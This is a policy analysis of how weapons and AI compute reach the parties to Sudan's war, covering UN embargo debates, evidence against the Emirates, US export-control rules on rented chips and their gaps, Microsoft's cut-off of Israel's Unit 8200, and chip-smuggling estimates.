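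Besides Russia and China, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia, Somalia and Pakistan had reservations about extending the arms embargo to the whole country, according to Benin Web TV's *Soudan : l’ONU prolonge d’un mois l’embargo sur les armes au Darfour*. Yet Somalia, speaking also for Congo and Liberia, had warned the Council that summer of an "unchecked influx of illegal arms" into Sudan, a United Nations meeting record shows. So a government can want to stop the flow of weapons and still oppose an embargo that would restrict a recognised army.

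*UAE urges UN Security Council to expand Sudan arms embargo* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that the Emirates publicly called for an embargo on all of Sudan and all the warring parties. They said it would protect civilians and help end the war. It would also have added few restrictions for a state supplying the RSF, because sending weapons to Darfur is already illegal. The new restrictions would have fallen mainly on states that sell to the army. A state can sincerely want such an embargo and still benefit from it, so its support is poor evidence about its own conduct.

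The United States withdrew the proposal when it could not win enough support. After a one-month extension in September, the Council voted unanimously on 8 October to extend the existing embargo until 11 December 2026 and the experts' mandate until 11 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council approves another technical rollover of Sudan sanctions* (2026). UA.News' *UN Security Council extends Sudan sanctions until 11 December* (2026) notes that about half the members reportedly preferred a one-year renewal for Darfur alone.

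A month later the Council moved to keep drone parts from the Houthis, the armed movement fighting Yemen's recognised government. It agreed to draw up a list of dual-use items and planned to decide on measures by 11 January, according to Arab News' *UN Security Council unanimously agrees moves to halt Houthi drone and missile*. Restricting drone parts was evidently not the main difficulty in Sudan. The Houthi measures target a single armed group, whereas the Sudan draft would also have restricted a government backed by a permanent member.

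Even the American draft might have done little to restrict compute. In its clause about drone systems, "related technologies" could reasonably include the small processors that guide drones, but it would be much harder to apply the term to a data centre that an army rents abroad.

### Chinese-made and Turkish-made weapons

The RSF used cheap, short-range drones in the first month of the war, and the army then armed civilian drones with Ukraine's help, according to *How Sudan Became a Laboratory for Drone Warfare, Thanks to Abu Dhabi* (Zaidan, 2026). After the army recaptured Khartoum in March 2025, the RSF turned to long-range drones. In May it attacked Port Sudan, the government's wartime base on the Red Sea, and cut the city's power.

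Which drones hit Port Sudan is still disputed. Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab had reported six Chinese-made CH-95 or FH-95 drones at Nyala's airport that April. Zaidan gives their range as 250 kilometres and thinks they could have reached Port Sudan, but Eurasia Review puts the distance from Nyala at more than 1,500 kilometres. The attackers must have launched from somewhere much closer or used another type of drone, unless the 250-kilometre figure is only the distance over which an operator can control the drone by radio.

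The army's best-known drone is the Akinci, a large Turkish-made aircraft that carries bombs and missiles. By September 2025 the defence publisher Janes had verified three Akinci crashes in Sudan. It had also identified a missile booster in RSF footage that closely resembled part of the FK-2000, a Chinese-made air-defence system. The army then added the HISAR-A, a Turkish-made air-defence system. In February 2026 one of the army's Akincis destroyed an FK-2000 in South Kordofan. The army also flies Iranian drones, according to Eurasia Review.

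Zaidan calls this a race between Chinese and Turkish technology. It fits Anderson's account of how aid to one side cancels out the other's advantages, since air defences arrived to counter drones, and then better drones and more air defences followed. Zaidan's label can mislead because the state that makes a weapon may not be the one that supplies it. China made the RSF's drones, but the evidence suggests the Emirates delivered them.

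The competition has killed many civilians. Drone strikes killed over 1,100 between January and June 2026, about 80% of all recorded civilian deaths in that period, according to figures from UN under-secretary-general Rosemary DiCarlo that Zaidan cites. By the end of October, the UN had counted more than 2,200 civilian deaths that year. Eurasia Review reports that nearly three-quarters were linked to drones, which works out at about 1,600, including more than 300 in October.

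Both sides carried out deadly strikes. The UN's fact-finding mission for Sudan found that army strikes killed at least 70 people at a hospital in East Darfur. Amnesty International investigated nine RSF strikes that killed 37 civilians in and around the city of El Obeid. The 80% share may overstate the role of drones, because observers can record a strike on a large town more easily than shootings in places they cannot enter. A single ground offensive could also push the drone share below half. When the RSF captured the Darfur city of El Fasher in October 2025, about 6,000 people were killed in three days.

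### The evidence against the Emirates

Two UN bodies have investigated who supplies the RSF. The Panel of Experts monitors the embargo for the Security Council, and the fact-finding mission reports to the Human Rights Council on violations of human rights and the laws of war.

Some of their evidence is military equipment that can be traced to an earlier sale. Mortar rounds captured from an RSF convoy in North Darfur in November 2024 had the same serial number as rounds that Bulgaria said it had exported to the Emirates in 2019, according to Reuters' *UN panel investigates Emirati links to seized weapons in Darfur* (2025). allAfrica's *Sudan*, citing a confidential UN document, reports that investigators also traced British-made targeting systems, and British engines inside Emirati armoured vehicles, to RSF positions.

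The Panel found that the RSF brought in drones, weapons and foreign fighters on flights from N'Djamena, the capital of Chad, to Nyala, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Boeings Identified in Carrying Weapons for Sudan’s RSF, UN Experts Find*. A joint investigation by Der Spiegel, Lighthouse Reports and others described a second route from the Emirates through eastern Libya, by sea to Benghazi or by cargo plane to desert airbases, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026).

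In September 2026 the fact-finding mission said it had grounds to believe that people and organisations in the Emirates, Chad, Libya and Somalia formed a network supplying the RSF. It also said that up to 2,000 Colombian contractors had helped the RSF run drones and other advanced weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Foreign support, drones fuel Sudan war and possible war crimes* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *From Bogotá to El Fasher* (Shea, 2026) traced hundreds of the Colombians to Global Security Services Group, a company in Abu Dhabi. In a confidential report that November, the Panel also found "conclusively" that the company had hired the Colombians, and that they had passed through a base in Somalia linked to the Emirates, according to Bloomberg's *UAE Backed Colombian Mercenaries Fighting in Sudan, UN Finds*. Amnesty states in allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026) that the Emirates provided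 two types of Chinese-made drone that the RSF uses, the Wing Loong II and the FeiHong-95.

The Emirati government denies all of this. Its foreign ministry told Bloomberg that it had "not provided arms or any kind of military support" in Sudan, and that it had investigated the security company and given the Panel its findings. The National (2026), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reports that the UAE told the fact-finding mission it had found no evidence linking organisations under its jurisdiction to mercenaries. In April 2025 the UAE also claimed that a Panel report refuted the Sudanese army's accusations (Rasheed, *UN report refutes Sudanese army claims, UAE Permanent Mission issues statement*). Sudan disputed that reading in a letter to the Council.

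The evidence that weapons and fighters reached the RSF from or through the Emirates is strong, because separate investigators found it by different methods. The evidence about who gave the orders is less direct. The Panel's firmest finding concerns a private company, and the Bulgarian serial number shows where the mortar rounds went in 2019 but not who sent them on. Government involvement is very likely but inferred, since a private company could hardly have acquired large combat drones and flown them across several countries without official help.

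Investigators know much less about the army's suppliers. The fact-finding mission said its work on them was at an early stage, although it had already found that foreign drones had extended the army's reach. The public record may be uneven partly because of where investigators looked first.

### No public evidence of data-centre compute

There appears to be no public evidence that either side in Sudan has used data-centre compute, whether through its own AI chips, rented capacity or a hosted model. The UN and human rights findings describe drones, air defences, vehicles, ammunition and foreign fighters. They don't indicate that the drones in Sudan choose targets with onboard AI, as Russia's reportedly have in Ukraine. Large armed drones can do great damage with human crews controlling them from the ground, and the RSF had Colombian contractors to help operate them.

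The lack of evidence is only a weak reason to think neither side has used such compute. Investigators in Sudan have relied on wreckage, serial numbers, satellite images and flight records, and a rented account abroad would leave none of these. If the Emirates or one of the army's backers analysed drone footage for its client in a data centre in its own country, the methods that exposed the weapons deliveries would probably miss it.

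### Weapons and chips for the supplier

The Emirates depend on American suppliers for much of their own military and computing equipment. During his second term, President Trump has bypassed holds in Congress to speed up more than a billion dollars in weapons sales to the Emirates, according to Common Dreams, a progressive American news site. His government also agreed to give the Emirates access to hundreds of thousands of advanced chips a year.

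In July 2026 the US Commerce Department eased controls on exports to the United Arab Emirates. It removed the country from the groups it flags for concerns about missiles and chemical and biological weapons, and put it in a more favourable tier with allies such as Japan and South Korea. The Emirati government and approved companies based there could then obtain many sensitive goods, including AI chips and military equipment, without a licence (Hawkins, 2026, *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*). The rule took effect on 10 July, while the RSF was attacking El Obeid and UN officials were warning of another massacre.

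A small part of this supply would be very useful in a war like Sudan's. If "hundreds of thousands" means 300,000 chips, a thousandth of one year's deliveries would be 300 chips, more than the roughly 230 estimated earlier for transcribing Israel's archive of intercepted calls in a year. The RSF could use such chips remotely while they stayed in the Emirates, though there is no evidence that it has done so.

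### Two votes in the Senate

Some American legislators wanted to use the weapons sales as leverage. In June 2026 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee considered the PEACE in Sudan Act, a bill that would allow but not require the president to sanction foreigners who fund the war. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, proposed two amendments (Common Dreams, 2026).

One proposal would have banned transfers of American military equipment to the Emirates for as long as they supported the RSF. It failed 15 to 7. Four Democrats, Jeanne Shaheen, Chris Coons, Tammy Duckworth and Jacky Rosen, joined every Republican except Rand Paul in voting no. The other would have restricted arms sales to any country that armed either side. Shaheen and Rosen supported it, but it failed 13 to 9.

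The broader version treated the two sides equally, which may explain why it did better. It could also have affected more American partners. Turkey, a NATO ally, might have been covered if officials had decided the Turkish government was responsible for the army's Akinci drones.

Coons said he would have backed the amendment "enthusiastically" but feared it would keep the whole bill from passing the Republican-controlled Senate. Even if he and Duckworth had both switched their votes, the broader amendment would have failed on an 11–11 tie. Duckworth gave no reason for her vote, and Common Dreams reports none from the Republicans. One guess is that the Republicans wanted to protect a security partner or leave the decision to the president.

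Van Hollen argued that the United States should use its leverage instead of only talking about ending the killing. A report he issued with Representative Sara Jacobs in 2025 found that the Emirates were still arming the RSF after telling Washington they were not. He doubted that Trump would accept limits on arms to the Emirates, citing Trump's financial ties to them, and said he aimed to "keep the pressure on". Later that summer he and 20 other senators sent the State Department a letter, which allAfrica published, asking it to stop certain arms sales to the Emirates. None of the four Democrats who had voted against the Emirates amendment signed the letter.

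The letter quoted Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who had said in November 2025 that "something needs to be done to cut off the weapons" reaching the RSF. The US government pushed for a wider UN embargo and imposed sanctions on some organisations accused of sending fighters, but it did not make the Emirates' purchases depend on what they did in Sudan.

### How pressure on a middleman works

A state that passes aid to a warring party has its own reasons for doing so, and its suppliers can change its mind only by threatening something it values more. Let V be what the middleman gains from backing its client, L what it would lose if its own supplier cut it off, and q the chance, in its view, that the supplier would really do so. It has reason to stop only if:

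qL > V

As an invented example, if the Emirates would lose 100 by being cut off from American goods and gain 10 by backing the RSF, a threat would be enough to deter them if they thought it had more than a 10% chance of being carried out. The American votes matter because they affect how likely the Emirates think a cut-off is. The Emirates have so much to lose that even a modest threat might work, but a 15–7 defeat followed within weeks by looser export rules gives them little reason to expect a cut-off.

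Chips probably give Washington more leverage over the Emirates than weapons do. The RSF's drones are Chinese-made, so an American arms ban would not remove them, and the Emirates could buy other weapons from China, Turkey or Europe. But the Emirates would struggle to replace hundreds of thousands of American AI chips, because Huawei's output is much smaller than Nvidia's. Van Hollen's amendments dealt with military equipment and arms sales, and would apparently not have restricted chips for commercial data centres.

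The July rule also made it harder for officials to apply pressure quietly. When each shipment needs a licence, they can delay one over a diplomatic dispute without passing a law or making a public accusation. Once the buyer no longer needs a licence, the government can regain that power only by writing a new rule, a slower and more openly hostile step.

If the United States cut off the Emirates as a middleman, American chip companies would lose a large customer, and the government might lose help on other matters in the region. Britain appears to have faced a similar choice. It approved further exports of similar military equipment to the Emirates after the Security Council received evidence that British-made items had reached the RSF, according to a press report excerpted in Briefly's *UK military equipment used by militia accused of genocide found in Sudan*. In *U.S., U.K. Must Stop Tiptoeing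 Around UAE Support for Sudan RSF*, Ali and Keith (2026) urge governments and companies to put the Emirates' reputation at risk. That would hurt supplier countries less than giving up sales, but the Emirates have already withstood several years of public accusations.

An agreement among supplier states to withhold compute would run into the same problem if it covered only direct sales to the warring parties. Even if the United States never sold a chip to the RSF, the agreement would still allow a data centre in Abu Dhabi filled with American chips to provide the group with computing power.

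## Cutting off chips, rented compute and hosted models

The United States has the widest powers to stop a data centre like the one in Abu Dhabi from serving a party to a war. It already requires licences for AI chips going to many countries, and on 19 November 2026 it began to restrict whom foreign data centres may serve with those chips. Officials wrote these rules mainly with China in mind, and in other countries' wars they leave out several of the fighting states, most small users and nearly all hosted models.

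### Which wars the chip licences cover

Country Group D:5 is the US export-control list of countries under a US arms embargo. The State Department decides which countries are under embargo, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses chip exports. An exporter needs a licence to send an advanced AI chip to any D:5 country, whoever the buyer is. It also needs one to sell to a company elsewhere if that company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country.

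In October 2023 the group had 23 members, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 in December 2026. At least six governments on the 2023 list were fighting wars in 2026: Russia, Sudan, Burma (Myanmar), the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Somalia and South Sudan. Others, including Libya, Syria, Lebanon and the Central African Republic, have had intermittent fighting. The list also included countries at peace, such as Cuba and Zimbabwe.

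Ukraine and Israel have never been in the group, so the licence requirement restricts Russia but not Ukraine. Mali, whose army has fought jihadist rebels for years, was also outside it in 2023. Yemen was in one of the wider groups, for which sales need a licence but there is a presumption of approval, although separate US sanctions bar sales to the Houthis. In Sudan the requirement applies to the whole country, so it covers both the army and the RSF. That is broader than the UN embargo, which covers only Darfur.

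Officials review licence applications for most D:5 countries with a presumption of denial, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). China is a partial exception, because BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau to case-by-case review in January 2026. China can therefore get some chips more easily than South Sudan can, and a Chinese company could then use them to serve a client at war, unless its licence forbids that.

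### How US law follows a foreign-made chip

TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips in Taiwan, so a law that covered only exports from the United States would miss most of them. The US foreign direct product rule covers them by applying US export law to chips made abroad using certain American technology, software or equipment, which all the leading chipmakers use.

US law still applies to the chip after someone builds it into another product. For example, it covers a TSMC-made chip in a server that a company in Taiwan builds and sells to a data centre in Kenya (National Law Review, 2026). US export law usually ignores a small share of American content in a foreign product, but sellers can't use that exemption when they know the chips will be used in a way that the November rule restricts.

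A buyer could also design its own chip and pay a foreign factory to make it. The November rule restricts this by tying the licence requirement to the designer. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), Israeli designers can't qualify for the easier "authorized" status, so their business faces immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. Israel is a party to a conflict, but the restriction is unrelated to its wars and doesn't stop its army from buying Nvidia's chips.

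The weakness of relying on US law is that it constrains companies only if they fear losing American technology or customers. TSMC has a great deal to lose, but a small trading firm that smuggles one shipment and then dissolves has almost nothing, and Huawei has already operated under US restrictions for years.

### The 12 million limit on rented compute

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy an advanced chip could apparently still rent one in Malaysia. The Institute for Security and Technology, a research group in California, calls remote access a "path of least resistance" for such companies in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. BIS tried to stop this with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule is in force, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change it.

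Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the data centre will give D:5 companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A D:5 company is one that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS will review applications case by case, which is milder than the presumption of denial for most physical shipments to D:5 countries.

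TPP is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 990 × 16 is roughly 15,800. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) uses the exact figure of 15,832:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre can therefore give D:5 companies 757 H100s without crossing the limit. Newer chips are more powerful, so 334 of Nvidia's B200s or 223 of its B300s are enough to exceed the limit.

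This limit constrains a company that wants to train a leading model much more than it constrains an army. By the earlier estimate, transcribing Israel's archive of intercepted calls would take about 230 chips for a year, or 3.6 million TPP, which is less than a third of the limit. With 757 chips, an army could transcribe the archive in about 110 days. It could also train a fairly capable general-purpose model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, released in late 2024, on chips with about the same computing speed as the H100. At that rate, the training would take 757 chips five months, not counting failed experiments.

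BIS set the limit to make advanced models harder to train, so this gap isn't surprising. But the rule's preamble also lists military and intelligence work among the dangers, and much of that work needs far less compute.

### Small users and separate providers

BIS adds up all the access D:5 companies receive at one data centre, or across "linked" data centres. Data centres are linked if they share resources and workloads as a unified whole, even if the connection is only digital. So an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting one customer's work among several buildings that it runs as a single system.

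The customer, however, can apparently divide its work among unrelated providers. If it rented 700 H100s from each of four companies with separate systems, it would have 2,800 chips while each provider stayed below the limit. Training one large model across the four would be slow and awkward, but dividing up the analysis of phone calls or drone footage would be easy. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have counted purchases by customer instead, allowing each customer 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. The government never enforced it, and the November rule formally repealed it.

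An older rule closes part of the gap for small users. Since 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere "for an entity" with headquarters in a D:5 country. BIS now says this includes a remote customer that uses more than half of a data centre's computing capacity. This test has no minimum size. The table applies both tests to H100s and assumes that the exporter knows about the customer and that no other D:5 company uses the data centre.

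| What the D:5 customer rents | Size of each data centre | More than half? | Over 12 million TPP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 230 chips | 300 chips | Yes | No |
| 230 chips | 1,000 chips | No | No |
| 800 chips | 10,000 chips | No | Yes |
| 700 chips from each of four unconnected providers | 10,000 chips | No | No |

A small data centre built for one army would fail the first test. The same army could rent as many chips in a large commercial data centre without triggering either test, and its use would be hardest to notice there.

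### Customer checks and existing customers

Under the November rule, a company selling chips to a data centre has to get information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether anyone in a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls its customers. If the data centre refuses or can't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

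The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre starts serving D:5 companies above the limit, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips haven't moved. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this applies to anyone who possesses the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them. In principle, the United States could therefore cut off compute after the chips have been exported.

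A cut-off under the rule would still be slow for existing customers. Data centres that already served D:5 companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. An army could use a period like this to copy its data and find another provider.

The largest gap is inside the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute. Chips in an American data centre haven't been exported, and National Law Review concludes that the rule's text doesn't cover compute rented there. Other laws fill some of the gap. In January 2025, for example, the US Treasury sanctioned the commanders of Sudan's army and the RSF, which generally bars American companies from dealing with either man. But sanctions apply to the people and organisations the government names and to companies they own, and a front company may hide its owner.

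### Whether a ministry or militia is a "company"

BIS calls the restricted customers "companies headquartered in" a D:5 country in the rule's summary, but its explanation of the new control refers to an "entity" with headquarters there. A defence ministry is plainly an entity, but few people would call it a company. Most of the law firms use one wording or the other without discussing the difference. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) gives the broadest reading, in which the rule covers entities located in D:5 countries or owned or controlled by people or entities there.

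The purpose of the rule favours the broad reading. BIS wants to keep computing power from supporting foreign military and intelligence work, and it would be odd to restrict a Russian software company but not the Russian defence ministry. The narrow reading follows the word BIS chose when it summarised the new control. A company facing a penalty could fairly argue that the government should have written "entity" throughout if it meant to include armies. BIS could settle the question with one sentence of guidance but doesn't appear to have done so. The older rule uses "entity", so it fits ministries and militias better.

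Militias pose another difficulty because they often do business through companies abroad. In 2023 the US Treasury sanctioned a trading company in the Emirates, saying that a brother of the RSF's leader controlled it. If a company like that rented compute, checks on the company's ownership and control ought to reveal its connection to Sudan. The same checks might not reveal the connection of a contractor like the Abu Dhabi company accused of hiring Colombians for the RSF, because its owners need not be Sudanese.

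BIS has partly anticipated this by covering compute provided "to or for" a D:5 company. Holland & Knight explains that a licence can be required when a customer from an unrestricted country trains models for a D:5 company or supplies models to it. But if the customer's real client is a militia, the government again has to show that a militia counts as a D:5 company.

Shipments into a D:5 country need a licence whether the buyer is a ministry, a militia or a shop, so this uncertainty does not affect them.

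### The dispute over legal authority

BIS may not have had the legal power to restrict rented compute in this way. In 2009 it advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It repeated that view in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

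BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to expand its powers. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), but it has not become law. The Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, told Congress that controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access. If he was right, BIS has issued a regulation that Congress had not yet authorised.

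BIS responds that it still regulates goods, because it controls where chips may go and what their owners may use them for, which includes renting them to a D:5 company. It also says that the 2023 phrase "for an entity" has always covered a data centre's main remote customer, and it tells companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. National Law Review mocks the idea that the ban had always existed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deals "contestable".

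The rule seems strongest when it applies to new shipments, because the United States has long refused exports based on their intended use. It is weaker when it requires a foreign data centre to get a licence to keep renting out chips it already has. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition such a licence would lift. The stated penalty for continuing without one is "future export restrictions", which matter only to operators that want more American chips.

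BIS said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that officials disagreed over whether to issue it. Any state that wants to cut off rented compute quickly in a war would do better to pass a clear law beforehand than to rely on a strained reading of an export law while providers look for reasons to keep a customer.

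### The Emirates and the diversion-risk countries

The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need a licence if the supplier files monthly reports. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries to the list, and BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. The government created these powers to stop chips from being diverted to China, but it could also use them against a state that lends compute to a warring party.

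Law firms describe the United Arab Emirates' position differently. Holland & Knight lists the Emirates as another new destination that needs a licence, with an exception for certain approved entities, while Jones Day names only the five diversion-risk countries. The two accounts are compatible because the November rule includes a licence requirement for the Emirates but doesn't add a new one. A&O Shearman explains that the rule applies to the Emirates only to the extent that the July 2026 rule already required a licence. The July rule still required one for advanced chips unless every end user was on an approved list, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026).

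The approved list matters more for Sudan than the wording. The government agencies on it include the defence ministry and armed forces. It also includes the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 and its cloud business Core42, but only for 270 days, until early April 2027. To stay on the list after that, they must become "U.S. companies" or apply for approval. Other Emirati companies still need a licence, though officials presume approval.

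Being on the list doesn't exempt anyone from end-use rules such as the November limit, so an approved Emirati data centre would need a licence to give Sudanese companies more than 757 H100s' worth of compute. But the November rule probably wouldn't prohibit the Emirati armed forces from using 300 chips in a much larger data centre to analyse drone footage for the RSF. Even if the RSF counted as a company, that use would fall below both the 12 million limit and the one-half test. There is no public evidence that the Emirati armed forces have done this.

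BIS could go further without writing a general rule. It can tell individual companies that they need a licence to supply specified items to certain people or destinations, because of the risk that the items will be put to the restricted data-centre use. It is unclear whether that power could cover an army using only a few hundred chips.

### Models that run on their provider's computers

Hosted models are harder to bring under export law because the customer receives only the model's answers. According to Legal 500, BIS has long held that a foreigner's use of software on an American server is not an export if the foreigner doesn't download the software or receive controlled technology. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of some models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but the November rule repealed that control too.

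The November rule could still cover a hosted model indirectly, since supplying models "for" a D:5 company can count as providing compute. An army would rarely reach the limit this way, because a provider's chips serve many customers at once and one army's questions might occupy only a few of them at a time. BIS also hasn't explained how a provider should calculate one customer's share.

In 2026 the US government tried controlling models more directly by requiring a licence for those of one developer, Anthropic. It later ended the requirement. Such an order could quickly close a gap in the general rules, but it would have little lasting effect on an army that could switch to another developer's model.

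The provider can always close the account. An army might then reach the same model through a reseller or another company's cloud, as the Israeli military used OpenAI's models through Microsoft. It could also run an open-weight model on its own hardware. A model with 70 billion parameters takes about 70 gigabytes of memory at eight bits each, so it fits on a single H100, which has 80 gigabytes, with a little room left for the text it is processing. A larger army would need more chips to handle more requests, but it wouldn't need thousands to start. An army that switched to an open model would lose whatever advantage in quality the best hosted models have over the best open ones. That might matter a great deal for planning a cyberattack and very little for translating a routine phone call.

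### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's action against Israel's Unit 8200 is the clearest public case of a company withdrawing compute from a military user during a war. Microsoft opened a review after the Guardian and its partners described the unit's Azure archive on 6 August 2025. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Microsoft has rules against mass surveillance of civilians, and Smith said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account.

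Smith also said Microsoft had examined its own business records, not the customer's content. So a provider can sometimes find enough evidence to act without reading an army's files. But Microsoft had hosted the unit's data for years and began this review only after journalists described what the unit was doing.

Microsoft acted seven weeks after the August article, and by then the archive had apparently gone. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved up to 8,000 terabytes out of a data centre in the Netherlands within days of the article. A move that fast is technically plausible, since copying 8,000 terabytes at 100 gigabits per second takes about 7.4 days. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud.

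An unnamed Israeli security official said Microsoft's withdrawal had not damaged the military's capabilities, but an official would say so even if it had. Nobody outside the military appears to have measured the effect. The unit probably had to do some work to move its data and rebuild its tools elsewhere. Microsoft also kept many of its other contracts with the Israeli military, so the withdrawal was only partial.

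A company can act when its government won't, but it can cut off only its own customers. Microsoft acted alone, so the unit could still turn to another provider. Israel had already signed a large cloud contract with Google and Amazon in 2021. All three companies are American, so the US government could have bound them with one order, but it issued none. An order that took effect without notice might also have stopped the unit from copying its archive.

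### Owned and rented capacity

A cut-off affects an army that owns chips very differently from one that rents them. Suppose an army owns 1,000 chips and can't buy replacements, and 9% of the remaining chips fail each year. That is close to the rate implied by the chip and memory faults that Meta recorded while training its Llama 3 model, although technicians may have been able to repair some of those. After three years the army still has:

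1,000 × 0.91³ ≈ 750 chips

An army that owns 1,000 chips and cannot replace those that fail has about 620 working chips after five years. Over the first three years, it loses only about 13% of the computing it would have had if it could replace every failed chip. An army that rents 1,000 chips loses access to all of them when the provider closes its account.

War could make owned chips fail much faster. At a 20% yearly loss, only about 510 of the 1,000 would survive three years. A thousand H100-class chips draw about a megawatt before cooling, and an enemy can bomb the building that houses them or the power station that supplies it. The army also needs spare parts and technicians, which may be hard to replace under an embargo. But it can run the chips less intensively than Meta did and use parts from broken servers to repair others.

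An army cut off from new chips may suffer more from its existing chips becoming outdated than from their failing. The B300 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 54,000, about 3.4 times that of the H100, so an opponent that can still buy new chips gets much more computing from each one. A chip embargo might therefore do little in its first year but leave the army well behind by the third, if the war lasts that long and the opponent keeps its supplier.

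An army that is cut off from rented compute may lose only days or weeks if another provider accepts it, as one apparently did with Unit 8200. Governments that expect a cut-off can also buy chips beforehand. Many presumably would once suppliers had cut off customers a few times, since 1,000 H100s cost about $34 million at their launch price, less than many air forces pay for one fighter jet. A rebel force with no secure building to house the chips would find this harder.

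### Chinese chips, smaller models and processors in weapons

Huawei's AI chips are the most obvious substitute. By outside estimates, its Ascend 910C performs about 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, roughly 80% of the H100's speed. At that speed, about 290 of them could replace 230 H100s. If real performance were only 60% of the H100's, the army would need about 380.

In June 2025 a senior US export-control official estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and 380 chips would have been about 0.2% of that. Chinese companies want more chips than Huawei can make, so it has little commercial reason to export many. But the Chinese government could easily spare a few hundred for a client it cared about.

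Using Huawei's Ascend chips would take some work, because most AI software was written for Nvidia's chips and an army's technicians would have to adapt and test their own programs. Many popular open models already run on Huawei's chips, so ordinary transcription or image search would take less work than unusual military software. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Ascend chips anywhere could break US law, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. The warning is unlikely to deter an army already under a US arms embargo, though it may deter commercial buyers such as a bank in Malaysia.

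China could also rent out computing capacity from its own data centres. The November rule makes this somewhat harder, because Chinese cloud companies now need licences for large amounts of American compute in other countries. The rule doesn't affect Huawei chips inside China. If China didn't join a cut-off, its compute would still be a good substitute for small and medium-sized needs, though not for a customer that wanted hundreds of thousands of chips.

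Smaller models reduce the need for any of these chips. OpenAI released the weights of its speech-recognition model Whisper in 2022. The largest version has about 1.5 billion parameters, takes up roughly three gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and runs on a good gaming computer. An army could transcribe calls on a few dozen such machines and keep its data-centre chips for harder jobs. Accuracy would suffer most on poor recordings and little-studied dialects, which are common in intercepted calls, and the machines would take far longer to process an archive the size of Israel's.

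Processors inside weapons are the hardest to cut off. A small drone module is rated at only a few hundred TPP, below the lowest threshold in the US controls on advanced chips. Someone could buy tens of thousands of them before their combined rating reached 12 million TPP, and the November rule wouldn't count them anyway. An army that had lost all its data-centre compute could still fly the drones it had. It would find it harder to retrain their vision models after the enemy changed its vehicles or camouflage, unless it had kept a few larger chips for this.

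## Checking where chips are and who uses them

If two suppliers agreed to withhold compute, each would want to know whether the other was still supplying its client. The longer cheating went undetected, the more the cheater could gain. The best evidence on how well governments can track compute comes from American efforts to keep AI chips out of China. Smugglers have moved far more chips into China than most armies would need.

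### How many chips get through

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a similar estimate of 466,000, with a 90% range of 211,000 to almost 1.1 million. A ChinaTalk analyst's figure of 452,000 is even closer, but it is in H100-equivalents and corresponds to about 378,000 actual chips.

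Epoch AI estimated the flow of smuggled chips in two ways and combined the results. First, it listed the chips that, according to indictments and press investigations, had left lawful supply chains. It discounted allegations that might be false and scaled up the total to account for undetected smuggling. Second, it multiplied the number of black-market dealers in China by the number of chips each probably sells, then added an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers.

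The largest uncertainty is what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI put it between 10% and 80%. Its middle guess of 25% came partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The known diversion cases involve about 157,000 chips. If every allegation were true, an 80% detection rate would imply about 196,000 smuggled chips in total, and a 10% rate would imply 1.57 million.

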